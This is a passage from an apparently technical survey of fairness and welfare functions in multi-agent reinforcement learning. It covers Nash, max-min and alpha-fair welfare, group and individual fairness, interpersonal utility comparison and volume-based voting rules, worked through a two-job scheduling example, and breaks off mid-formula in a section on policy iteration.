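A defender of max-min or Gini welfare would reject the ratio axiom because it excludes information that these functions use. With the original rewards, agent 2 is worse off than agent 1 under B and does better under A. After the change, agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 under both policies and does better under B. If the numbers measure how well off the agents are, a rule that gives priority to the worse-off agent should now rank the policies differently.

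Such a defender would also find it hard to accept that Nash welfare ranks (1, 100) and (0.5, 200) equally, so that doubling the return of an agent who already has a hundred times as much makes up for halving the other's. Someone who maximises the sum would prefer the second outcome, since the gain is 100 and the loss is 0.5, but anyone who thinks the worst-off agent's position matters most would prefer the first.

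A welfare function can violate the ratio axiom and still rank policies the same way when every agent's return is multiplied by the same number. Kim and colleagues list this property, independence of scale, among the axioms that characterise power means, and Gini welfare has it too. The ratio axiom is much stronger, because it requires the ranking to stay the same even when each agent's return is multiplied by a different number. It is more convincing when each agent's rewards are in arbitrary units than when they all share a unit such as hours of waiting or years of life. Mandal and Gan's theorem therefore supports Nash welfare mainly for people who already doubt that the agents' returns are comparable.

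Max-min also does not guarantee Pareto optimality. One option is to add Zhang and Shah's second term. Another is to use leximin, which compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Siddique and colleagues describe leximin as the limit of Gini welfare when each weight is vastly larger than the next. Leximin guarantees Pareto optimality but violates continuity. For example, it ranks (1, 2) between (1, 3) and (0.5, 5), but no mixture of those two is exactly as good as (1, 2).

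### How much Nash welfare guarantees each agent

Nash welfare also comes with a guarantee for each agent. Mandal and Gan prove that, if some policy gives every agent a positive value, the Nash-optimal policy gives each of the N agents at least 1/N of what it would get under the max-min policy. Let Vᵢ* be agent i's value under the Nash-optimal policy and Vᵢ its value under any other policy. Since no small move towards the other policy can raise the product,

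V₁/V₁* + V₂/V₂* + … + V_N/V_N* ≤ N.

This is the condition for proportional fairness from the networking papers, with values in place of data rates. No ratio is negative, so none can be larger than N.

The same argument works for any other policy, so under Nash welfare each agent gets at least 1/N of the most that any policy could give it, as if it had chosen the policy in one run out of N. In the two-job problem, job 1 could earn at most 4 and job 2 at most 1, and Nash welfare gives each job half of its maximum. No other split of turns gives both jobs at least half. Max-min gives job 1 only a fifth of its maximum. Maximizing the sum, or Gini welfare with w below 0.8, gives job 2 nothing.

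The guarantee is weak when there are many agents, and Mandal and Gan show that it cannot be improved in general. In their example, one action gives every agent the same small reward, and the other gives agent 1 almost nothing and every other agent a reward of 1. If there are ten agents and the small reward is 0.01, the max-min policy always takes the first action, so every agent gets 0.01 per step. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare takes the second action about 90% of the time, so nine agents get about 0.9 per step and agent 1 gets about 0.001.

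## The same cases judged by each notion

The papers that propose these notions of fairness mostly test them on different problems, which makes it hard to see where the notions conflict. The calculations here are new and apply each notion to the same small cases.

### The two jobs again

In the two-job problem, job 1 gets a share p of the turns, and the jobs earn on average 4p and 1 − p per turn. Suppose the scheduler's reward is the sum of these earnings. At γ = 0.9, serving job 1 has a Q⋆ of 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, and serving job 2 has a Q⋆ of 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. The meritocratic rule forbids favouring an action with a lower Q⋆, so p must be at least 1/2.

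Alpha-fair policies meet this requirement up to α = 1, where p is exactly 1/2, and break it for every larger α. The same is true for any number of jobs that take turns on one machine. If job i earns rᵢ per turn, its alpha-fair share is proportional to rᵢ^((1−α)/α), so jobs that earn less get more turns only when α is above 1. Max-min, with p = 1/5, also breaks the rule. In this problem, the meritocratic rule forbids exactly those policies that give a lower-earning job more turns than a higher-earning one. Approximate-choice fairness with a tolerance of 0.1 accepts p down to 0.45, which raises the limit on α only to about 1.17.

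If the scheduler instead earned a flat fee of 1 per turn, exact meritocratic fairness would require p = 1/2, even though nothing would have changed for the jobs. Group fairness has the same weakness if it compares what the decision-maker earns from each group. Under the flat fee, it would also give p = 1/2, leaving the jobs earning 2 and 0.5. Blandin and Kash make this criticism using repeat loans, where a default costs the applicant and the lender different amounts. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* therefore keeps a separate benefit function for the individual.

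Under Dwork's rule, the two jobs' chances of getting a turn can differ by at most d, the distance between the jobs. If one job's chance is p and the other's is 1 − p, this means |2p − 1| ≤ d. If the jobs count as identical, d = 0 and p must be 1/2. If d = 0.6, p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. That range includes both the max-min policy and the alpha-fair policy for α = 1/2, even though they favour different jobs.

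The two group rules also lead to different policies. Equal access gives each job half the turns, as Nash welfare does, while exact return parity requires p = 1/5. No policy satisfies both return parity and the meritocratic rule. Requiring a return of at least 0.5 for each job allows any p from 1/8 to 1/2.

If the machine can also stand idle, with a reward of 0 for both jobs, every policy that gives job 2 four times as many turns as job 1 satisfies exact return parity, and so does permanent idleness. Permanent idleness never maximizes an efficient welfare function, because (0.8, 0.8) is better for both jobs than (0, 0).

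A scheduler that maximises the sum under a parity constraint would also keep the machine running if doing so were free. Suppose instead that it costs the scheduler 2 per turn. Without the constraint, the scheduler always serves job 1 and makes a profit of 2 per turn. Under exact parity, the jobs earn at most 1.6 per turn between them, so the scheduler would lose at least 0.4 per turn and would switch the machine off, which is an extreme case of levelling down. A value-based controller would keep the machine running, but only because the list of returns leaves out the running cost. To include that cost, the controller would have to count whoever pays it as another agent.

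### Inequality inside a group

Suppose one policy gives the two members of group A returns of 4 and 0, and the two members of group B returns of 2 each. Both groups average 2, so return parity holds exactly, although one person gets nothing. A second policy gives all four people 2. The two policies are equal in both return parity and the sum of returns. Any welfare function that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle ranks the second policy higher, because it differs from the first only by a transfer of 2 from the best-off person to the worst-off.

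Under a third policy, both members of A get 1.5 and both members of B get 2. This policy violates exact return parity and lowers the total from 8 to 7. Alpha-fairness still ranks it above the policy that gives A's members 4 and 0 and B's members 2 each, for every α above about 0.3. A parity constraint can therefore require the policy that most of these welfare functions rank lower.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure such cases with inequality indices from economics. For n people with benefits bᵢ and mean benefit μ, the index they use in their experiments is

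I = 1/(2n) · Σ [ (bᵢ/μ)² − 1 ].

The generalized entropy index is the sum of a between-group part, calculated as if everyone received their group's average, and a within-group part. For (4, 0) and (2, 2) the index is 0.25, all of it within group A. For (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) it is 0.01, all of it between the groups. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) note in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that the between-group part can be zero while the total is positive.

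Speicher and colleagues found that methods designed to remove unfairness between groups can increase it within groups, sometimes by enough to raise total unfairness. Their experiments used one-time classifications of income and reoffending, so they do not show how often this happens over long runs of decisions. The index also shares a weakness with parity in that it does not measure how much people get, so it is zero whether everyone gets 2 or 0.02.

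Whether (4, 0) is individually fair depends on how similar the two members of A are, or on which of them is the better option for the decision-maker, so the returns alone are not enough to judge it.

### Every agent a group of its own

Dividing a population into smaller groups can only increase the between-group part of the index. Speicher and colleagues point out that when each person is a separate group, that part accounts for all the inequality. Return parity then requires a small gap between every pair of people, so it no longer misses the person in group A who gets nothing.

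Parity and value-based fairness now use the same people, rewards and period, but parity limits the gaps between returns, while value-based fairness maximises welfare. Of the returns (3, 3, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2), only the second satisfies parity with ε below 1, but every efficient welfare function ranks the first higher.

Equality between individuals in this sense differs from individual fairness. Speicher and colleagues observe that Dwork's rule violates anonymity because it depends on people's features, whereas their index depends only on the benefits.

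Value-based fairness can also overlook inequality inside groups if the agents are themselves groups, as they can be for Cousins and colleagues. Suppose a group's value is its members' average return. Two groups with member returns of (4, 0) and (2, 2) then have the same values as two groups with (2, 2) and (2, 2), since every group averages 2, and any welfare function of those values scores the two cases equally. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving each user a separate entry in the list of values. The problem therefore comes from averaging within groups rather than from parity itself.

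### Counting groups or counting people

Suppose a television channel has 90 viewers from a majority and 10 from a minority. It gives a share p of its airtime to programmes that only the majority enjoys, and the rest to programmes that only the minority enjoys. Each majority viewer's value is p, and each minority viewer's is 1 − p.

If each group counts as one agent, alpha-fairness gives each group half the airtime for every α above 0. If each person counts as one agent, the majority's share p satisfies p/(1 − p) = 9^(1/α), so the minority gets 10% of the airtime under Nash welfare (α = 1), 25% at α = 2 and close to 50% when α is very large. Max-min gives the minority 50% in both cases. Maximising the sum gives the minority nothing if each person counts as one agent, and rates all splits equally if each group does.

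Counting by group seems reasonable here, because otherwise a small minority gets very little. It seems much less reasonable for a clinic that gives appointments to one patient at a time. If the clinic has 90 majority and 10 minority patients, maximizing Nash welfare over the groups' averages gives each group half the appointments, so a minority patient gets nine times as many as a majority patient. Counting by person gives every patient the same number.

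Welfare functions usually give every agent the same weight, but Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, also allows unequal weights. He grants that these may seem contrary to fairness, but notes that they can represent population sizes. Splitting a group into subgroups with equal values then leaves welfare unchanged, whereas with equal weights the result depends on the grouping. If the channel's minority counted as two groups of five, equally weighted Nash welfare would raise its share of the airtime from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the viewers were the same.

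Parity gaps usually ignore group size. In an example by Speicher and colleagues, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the people a classifier should reject, and their false positive rates are 80% and 60%, respectively. Swapping the rates leaves the gap unchanged but lowers between-group inequality from 0.06 to 0.04, because the smaller group then has the higher error rate.

### The notions side by side

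| Notion | What it compares | Whose reward | Period | Information needed | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar treatment | Decision probabilities for pairs of people | Nobody's | Each decision | A measure of similarity | What people gain from decisions |
| Meritocratic rule | Chances of options in the same state | The decision-maker's | Each decision, judged by its long-run value | Q⋆ for every option | What the options themselves gain |
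| Equal access | Groups' acceptance rates | Nobody's | One decision or a whole run | Group membership, and qualifications for equal opportunity | The size of the benefit, and inequality within groups |
| Return parity | Groups' average returns | The groups' | The whole run | Group membership and the groups' rewards | Inequality within groups, and how high the returns are |
| Minimum return | Each return with a fixed minimum | The agents' or groups' | The whole run | Rewards and an agreed minimum | Inequality above the minimum |
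| Value-based fairness | All agents' returns together | The agents' | The whole run | Each agent's rewards and a welfare function | Why returns differ, and what agents have outside the run |

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) criticise the leading definitions of fairness for accepting inequality that "merit" justifies, considering only treatment within the algorithm, and ignoring inequality within groups. "Merit" here means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, rather than what the worker cares about, such as income.

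Value-based fairness with one entry per person avoids the first and third criticisms, but not necessarily the second. If job 2's owner has an outside income of 1 per turn, the owners' total incomes are 4p and 2 − p. Nash welfare gives job 1 every turn when applied to these totals, but splits the turns equally when applied only to earnings from the machine. A controller that ignores outside income may therefore help someone who is already well off.

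### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness need not conflict in principle. In his view, the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose a college believes that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on an admissions test. It can use an individual measure that treats a score of 1,500 from group A like 1,600 from group B, or a group measure that requires equal admission rates. If it believes instead that the gap reflects personal choices, it can compare raw scores or require only that its predictions be equally well calibrated in both groups.

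Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue, by contrast, that individual and group fairness are often formally incompatible. Suppose a model's scores are distributed differently in two groups, and someone adjusts them afterwards to make the results independent of group membership. The adjustment must give some people with equal scores different results depending on their group. If two people with the same score are at distance 0, Dwork's rule requires the same result for both, so the adjustment violates it.

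This proof relies on a similarity measure that ignores group membership, whereas Binns allows the college to use one that takes it into account. Both arguments can therefore be correct, but changing the measure can make it too easy for individual and group fairness to agree. If A's scores are more spread out as well as lower, adding 100 points to them will not generally equalise admission rates. The college could instead compare applicants by their rank within their group, but that would build parity into the measure. Binns's solution is convincing only if the college has independent evidence for its adjustment, and he acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to establish empirically and politically.

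Gajane and colleagues list the feasibility of group or individual fairness in reinforcement learning among the issues still to explore. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (*A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) say that absolute fairness is not achievable in practice, and they balance group and individual fairness against the main objective.

Binns's argument extends only partly to value-based fairness. In the two-job problem, someone who thinks job 2 earns less because of its owner's choices might favour equal turns, while someone who blames bad luck might favour equal earnings. Equal turns is the alpha-fair policy for α = 1, and equal earnings is the alpha-fair policy as α approaches infinity, so people can disagree about α because they disagree about why job 2 earns less.

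A welfare function can also recommend equal access. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) studies a decision-maker who must select a fixed share of a population. Each person has a baseline level of well-being, which is lower in the protected group, and selection raises or lowers it. Welfare is highest when the decision-maker selects the people whose selection would add most to it.

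In one of their scenarios, the decision-maker selects 60% of the population, and selection benefits the protected group somewhat less than everyone else. Alpha-fairness gives equal selection rates at α = 0.833 and selects a larger share of the protected group than of everyone else at α = 1. In another scenario, selection harms a third of the protected group, for example because people who cannot repay a mortgage lose their homes. If the decision-maker must select 80% of the population, no α gives equal rates, because equal rates would require selecting some of the people whom selection harms. Equal selection rates can therefore do too little for a disadvantaged group or harm some of its members.

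Other conflicts do not depend on the causes of inequality. Both (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) satisfy parity, but (0.8, 0.8) is better under an efficient welfare function, regardless of why job 2 earns less.

Redefining merit does not fully reconcile the meritocratic rule with value-based fairness either. Kasy and Abebe suggest working backwards from decisions to the welfare weights that would justify them. A scheduler that maximises a weighted sum of earnings will always serve the same job unless it gives a unit of return for job 2 exactly four times the weight of a unit for job 1. If merit means reward under those weights, the two jobs have equal merit, and exact meritocratic fairness requires equal turns. The alpha-fair policy for α = 2 still fails because it gives job 1 only a third of the turns. Of all the alpha-fair policies, only Nash welfare passes. A value-based controller can make the chances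 unequal to achieve a better distribution of returns.

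## Can the returns of different agents be compared?

Max-min fairness splits the machine so that both jobs earn 0.8 per turn, which is an equal outcome only if 0.8 means the same for each job. Rewards measured in money or hours of waiting saved at least share a unit, but rewards inferred from the agents' choices may not.

### What choices reveal

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best for that agent. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either, as long as the policy cannot affect the length of the run. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that an agent's behaviour therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in these ways. Behaviour may reveal even less, since demonstrations and comparisons can leave a set of equally plausible reward functions (*Robustness in the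 Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2025).

People's choices between pairs of options fix the scale of their rewards only if we assume how random those choices are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for such data, a person chooses A over B with a probability of 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that this determines the rewards up to a constant because the model assumes a fixed amount of randomness. If the randomness can vary, the choices determine neither the level nor the scale. Suppose two people care equally about an outcome, but one answers more erratically. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to each of them separately, the erratic person gets smaller rewards and so counts for less in a sum.

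### A dispute in economics

Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility, where utility is a number for how well off someone is. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that observation could not settle such comparisons, because nobody can measure what goes on in another person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he explained in 1981 that he considered the comparisons useful and necessary, and had only meant to make clear that they are normative.

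Ranking policies is very hard without comparing returns between agents. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can rank three or more options for every possible combination of individual preferences while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and not making one person a dictator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this holds even when each person's utility measures how strongly they prefer one option to another, if utilities can't be compared between people.

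John Harsanyi accepted that utilities can be compared between people and gave two arguments for adding them up. The first resembles Cousins and colleagues' story, in which someone who will get a random place in society maximises the average. In the second, a planner maximises expected social welfare and respects everyone's preferences between risky prospects. Harsanyi proved that welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the two-job problem, the weights decide which job gets every turn, and the choice switches from job 1 to job 2 when a unit for job 2 counts as much as four units for job 1.

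Sen took a middle position between assuming precise comparisons and allowing none. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. It seems obvious that it could not, even though nobody can measure either exactly. Sen proposed allowing a range of weights and ranking one policy above another only if it is better under all of them. If a unit for job 2 is worth between one and three units for job 1, job 1 should get every turn, but if the range is from two to eight, the method gives no ranking. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also looks for a compromise between the two extremes.

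### Scaling and shifting the two jobs

The table shows how job 1's share of the turns depends on how we write down the rewards. Rewriting the rewards in these ways doesn't affect what either job would choose for itself.

| Change to the returns (4p, 1 − p) | Sum | Nash welfare | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Job 2's rewards × 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Job 2's rewards × 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
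| 1 added to job 2's return | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 1 added to both returns | 1 | 7/8 | 1/5 |

Doubling job 2's rewards reduces its turns under max-min, because it now appears to need fewer turns to reach the same return. It doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, since the product doubles for every policy. Adding 1 to job 2's return, however, changes the product to 4p(2 − p), which rises until p = 1, so job 2 gets no turns. Job 2 appears to have a return of 1 even without a turn, so the controller can keep the product above zero without serving it.

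Each welfare function therefore needs particular comparisons to be meaningful:

| Welfare function | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Max-min | Levels: which agent is worse off |
| Sum | Units: which agent gains more from a change |
| Gini welfare | Levels and units |
| Alpha-fairness, with α other than 0 or 1 | Levels, units and a common zero |
| Nash welfare | A meaningful zero for each agent, but no common unit |

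Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, turn such results into a procedure for engineers. Engineers first decide which comparisons they can justify, then choose a welfare function that requires only those comparisons. This rules out some functions but leaves an ethical choice among the rest. If engineers can compare both levels and units, they can still choose the sum, max-min or Gini welfare. If they can compare only levels, they can choose max-min, but also a rule that depends only on the median agent or even the best-off one. Hall and colleagues single out max-min only by adding the weaker version of the Pigou-Dalton principle.

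### Negative returns and the fallback point

Returns are often negative, for example when they measure delays or damage. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, can then be higher for a worse outcome. It is 100 when two agents each get −10, but 25 when each gets 5. Kim and colleagues define power means only for positive returns, and Mandal and Gan assume rewards between 0 and 1.

Adding a constant makes negative returns positive, but the choice of constant can determine the policy. Suppose we measure the two jobs' returns by what they lose while waiting, which gives −4(1 − p) and −p. Adding 4 to the first and 1 to the second restores the original problem, and maximizing Nash welfare splits the turns equally. Adding 5 to both gives job 1 every turn, even though using the same constant looks fairer.

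John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem measures each party's gain from a fallback point, the outcome if they fail to agree, so any arbitrary constant added to an agent's returns cancels out. The solution maximises the product of these gains, which makes the division depend on the fallback. If both jobs get nothing without an agreement, they share the turns equally. If job 1 could instead use a slower machine of its own and earn 2 per turn, the product is (4p − 2)(1 − p), and job 1 gets three-quarters of the turns. A common objection to bargaining theories of justice is that a fallback based on the parties' relative strength leaves little room for redistribution.

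Hall and colleagues suggest a worst-case reference such as no service at all. In one of their examples, a grid operator must limit how much solar power households generate. A household first uses its own power and then exports the rest, and the operator does not know how much the household values either. If the reference is the point where a household exports nothing, its gain from generating more is proportional to its exports. The constant of proportionality does not affect Nash welfare, so the operator only needs to measure exported power. This works only for policies under which every household exports something.

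### Returns that run from 0 to 1

Another common solution is to normalise returns so that each agent's worst possible return becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. In the two-job problem, the normalised returns are p and 1 − p. The sum then ranks all splits the same, while max-min and every alpha-fair function with α above 0 split the turns equally, so the normalisation determines how the turns are split, which the choice of α was meant to do.

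Normalisation is a fairness judgement, because it assumes that moving from worst to best matters equally for every agent. Suppose two people compete for a prize that is worth one dollar if the first wins and ten dollars if the second does. Nash's solution gives each a 50% chance, as it would if the prize were worth one dollar to either. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its highest possible gain, does the same. Equal chances seem reasonable if the two people have equal claims to a chance of winning, but much less so if a clinic has one appointment, and one patient would be cured of a dangerous illness and the other of a mild rash.

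Comparing people by their most and least preferred outcomes is also problematic when they have expensive tastes or adaptive preferences. Someone satisfied only by luxuries needs more resources to reach a normalised return of 0.5 than someone who has learned to want little, who can reach it with very few.

The normalised returns also depend on options that nobody would use. Hall and colleagues give an example in which changing the costs of a third outcome breaks a tie between two others. The effect can be much larger for the two jobs. Suppose the scheduler could also corrupt job 2's data, with a reward of −9 for job 2 and 0 for job 1. Job 2's returns now range from −9 to 1, so its normalised return is 1 − p/10 if the scheduler never uses this option. Max-min then gives job 1 about 91% of the turns, and Nash welfare gives it all of them. In this example, taking the range only over efficient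 policies would prevent the problem.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues propose using only each agent's ranking of the policies, as in an election, so that returns don't have to be compared between agents. Counting policies one by one is impractical because the problem in their experiment has 243 states and six actions, which gives a number of deterministic policies with 190 digits.

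One way to compare agents is to replace their returns with ranks, based on volume in the polytope of occupancy measures. An agent's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume in which the agent's return is no higher than under that policy. A rank of 0.8 means that the policy gives the agent at least as high a return as 80% of occupancy measures drawn at random. Scaling or shifting the agent's rewards leaves its ranks unchanged.

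In the two-job problem, the polytope is simply the line from p = 0 to p = 1, so job 1 ranks a share p at p, and job 2 ranks it at 1 − p. Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules from voting theory and fair division:

| Rule | Policy it selects | Job 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | One that no coalition can block | 1/2 |
| Quantile fairness, maximised | The one whose lowest rank is highest | 1/2 |
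| α-approval | One that the most agents rank at α or higher | Between α and 1 − α, if α is at most 1/2 |
| Borda count | The one with the highest sum of ranks | Any |

The veto core lets a given percentage of the agents veto the same percentage of the policies. For example, a coalition with 60% of the agents blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to that policy, and the set makes up more than 40% of the volume of all policies. An unblocked policy always exists, up to a small tolerance. To find one, the algorithm goes through the n agents in turn and removes the policies that are worst for each, up to nearly 1/n of the original volume. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total normalised return.

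For quantile fairness, Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every agent, however many agents there are. Their proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of mass. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each agent, one such cut separates the policies that are better for that agent than the centre from those that are worse.

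No higher guarantee is possible in general. The proof uses a problem with one state where each agent likes a different action. This example does not establish the limit, because an equal split of the actions has a rank of about 63% for everyone when there are many agents. The argument works if each agent instead *dislikes* a different action, since the best guaranteed rank then approaches 1/e. The centre of mass does not depend on the agents' preferences, so the algorithm searches for the highest rank it can guarantee to all of them, which is often much higher than 1/e.

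The voting rules can be harder to compute. If agents approve only their own best policies, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, and so is getting within a factor of roughly √n of the maximum. The proof uses a network in which each node is an agent and each link is a state where the controller must favour one of the two linked agents. An agent is fully satisfied only if the controller favours it at every one of its links, so two linked agents can't both be fully satisfied. The largest group of fully satisfied agents is therefore the largest set of nodes with no links between them, and finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

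Approval voting is NP-hard for any α above 7/8. For α below 1/e it is easy, because some policy has every agent's approval. The difficulty of the Borda count is an open question, but a policy that every agent ranks at q or higher has at least a fraction q of the maximum Borda score.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulation of five warehouses in which an inspector can visit only one at a time and neglected warehouses develop problems. Each agent cares about some of the warehouses, and a random factor scales its penalties for incidents. The table gives averages over ten random instances. A lower Gini index means less inequality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

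| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The new rules did far better, but the test favours them because it scores every policy on returns normalised to run from 0 to 1, while the sum and leximin used the original returns with their random scales. If the scales had reflected real differences, such as one agent losing ten times as much as another from an incident, normalising would have removed those differences from the scores. The experiment also doesn't test leximin on normalised returns, which is unaffected by scale and doesn't require estimating volumes.

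For each instance, evaluating 500,000 random policies took up to two hours, and computing each rule then took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms. They also expect that agents could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as in ordinary elections. An agent would not gain by exaggerating the size of all its rewards, but it would if the controller maximised the sum of all agents' rewards.

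### What volume ignores

Volume depends on how we describe the actions. Suppose the scheduler has two actions that both give job 2 a turn. The polytope is now a triangle, and when job 1 gets a share p of the turns, its rank is 1 − (1 − p)² and job 2's is (1 − p)². Maximising the lowest rank now gives job 1 only 29% of the turns, compared with 50% before, although the shares each job could get have not changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the Borda count, which is sensitive to near-duplicate options.

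A policy can also rank high for an agent and still give it a low return. For example, an agent might get reward from only one of 101 actions in a problem with a single state. A policy that takes that action 5% of the time is better for the agent than 99.4% of random policies, but gives it only 5% of its highest possible return.

Most importantly, ranks do not express how much each agent has at stake. If job 2 earned a million per turn, the jobs would still get equal turns. Halpern and colleagues survey the problems that arise without this information when companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. With only one choice per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

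Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and η measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. The survey reports that, in the worst case for large η, the best possible average reward is about η/2 times what any method can achieve from one choice per person. The loss grows with η because people who choose consistently give the same answers whether they care a little or a lot. Under some further assumptions, two choices per person reveal enough to maximise any welfare function, and the time people take to answer also helps show how much they care.

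The volume method also relies on comparisons between agents. Quantile fairness treats two agents with the same rank as equally well served, and the Borda count treats a gain of 0.1 in one agent's rank as offsetting a loss of 0.1 in another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that social choice does not need comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but that one can defend the claim that it needs them in a broader sense.

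### What a return leaves out

Even when agents' returns are fully comparable, they may measure the wrong thing. Sen's question "equality of what?" began a long debate about whether justice concerns utility, resources, opportunities or what people are able to do and be. Resources are usually easier to compare than satisfaction, but people need different amounts of them. For example, cutting an hour from a wait adds the same return for a patient in pain as for one who has come for a check-up, unless the designer builds the difference into the reward.

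Returns also do not show what anyone deserves, so that information has to come from elsewhere. If job 2's owner paid for three-quarters of the machine, an equal split may be unfair to them. Nash welfare can account for this by raising each return to a power proportional to the owner's investment, which gives job 2 three-quarters of the turns.

The same is true of responsibility, which depends on whether inequality comes from people's circumstances or their own choices, as in Binns's college example. Van de gaer proposes averaging the outcomes of people with the same circumstances and then maximising the lowest average. A controller given only a list of returns cannot apply this rule, because the list does not show which agents share the same circumstances.

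Some standards of fairness don't require comparing utilities between agents. An allocation is envy-free if no agent would prefer another's share. Giving the two jobs equal turns meets this standard, but the max-min policy doesn't, because job 1 earns 0.8 per turn and would earn 3.2 with job 2's share. However, envy-freeness requires each agent to have a separate share that could be swapped, and many policies affect all agents through the same state of the world.

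Finally, a reward function inferred from behaviour may reflect an agent's mistakes as well as its interests. In a standard example from social choice theory, two men prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A controller that took their preferences as rewards would treat the duel as better for both, and every efficient welfare function would rank the duel above not fighting.

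## Why standard planning fails, and what replaces it

Once somebody has chosen a welfare function, the controller still has to find the policy that maximises it. When there is only one reward, planning algorithms find the best policy using the Bellman equation, which breaks a long run into single steps. Most welfare functions can't be broken up this way.

### What the Bellman equation needs

The sum of the agents' values causes no trouble. For a run of H steps, Ju and colleagues write the highest achievable sum from state s at step h as

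V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ { Σᵢ rₕ,ᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) },

with a value of zero after the last step. The controller finds the best action for every state at the last step, uses those values to find the best actions at the step before, and works back to the start.

This works because the sum of the agents' returns equals what they have collected so far plus what they will collect later, and the expected sum equals the sum of the expected values. The best way to continue from a state therefore doesn't depend on what the agents collected before reaching it, or on what they would have received if chance had led somewhere else.

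Non-linear welfare functions do not split into a sum over time steps. If agent 1 gets a reward of 3 only today and agent 2 gets 3 only tomorrow, the lowest reward is 0 on both days, but the lowest total is 3.

Suppose a coin toss leads to state L or state R. In L, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets nothing. In R, the controller chooses between the rewards (0, 4) and (1, 1), and it wants to maximise the lower of the two agents' values. Working backwards, it would choose (1, 1) in R, because the lower reward is then 1 instead of 0. The expected returns from the start would be (2.5, 0.5). Choosing (0, 4) gives (2, 2), which is much better for the worse-off agent. The right choice in R depends on what happens in L, although no run visits both. (A controller that maximised expected welfare, by applying the welfare function to each run separately, would choose (1, 1).)

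### Two arms

Cousins and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three tiny problems. Each has two agents, and the controller again maximises the lower value.

The simplest example has one state and two arms, which give the two agents rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Always choosing the same arm leaves one agent with nothing. Among policies that depend only on the state, the only optimal one chooses each arm with probability ½, which gives both agents a value of 5 when γ = 0.9. With a single reward, by contrast, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. A policy that can also depend on the time step wouldn't need to randomize here. When γ = ½, choosing agent 1's arm at the first step and agent 2's arm at every later step gives each agent a value of exactly 1.

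Standard algorithms can fail even on this problem. Policy iteration, one of the best known, computes the values of the current policy and then finds the policy that would be best to follow for one step before returning to the current one. With a single reward, repeating this leads to an optimal policy.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the current policy always chooses arm 1, so the current values are (10, 0). If the new policy chooses arm 1 with probability x, the algorithm calculates its values as (x + 9, 1 − x), where the 9 is agent 1's discounted future under the old policy. The lower value, 1 − x, is largest at x = 0, so the new policy always serves agent 2. The next iteration switches back to always serving agent 1. The algorithm alternates forever between the two worst policies, because each update uses a single step to compensate for the unfairness that would result if the old policy resumed afterwards.

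In general, if the current policy chooses arm 1 with probability x, the next one chooses it with probability

½ − γ/(1 − γ) · (x − ½),

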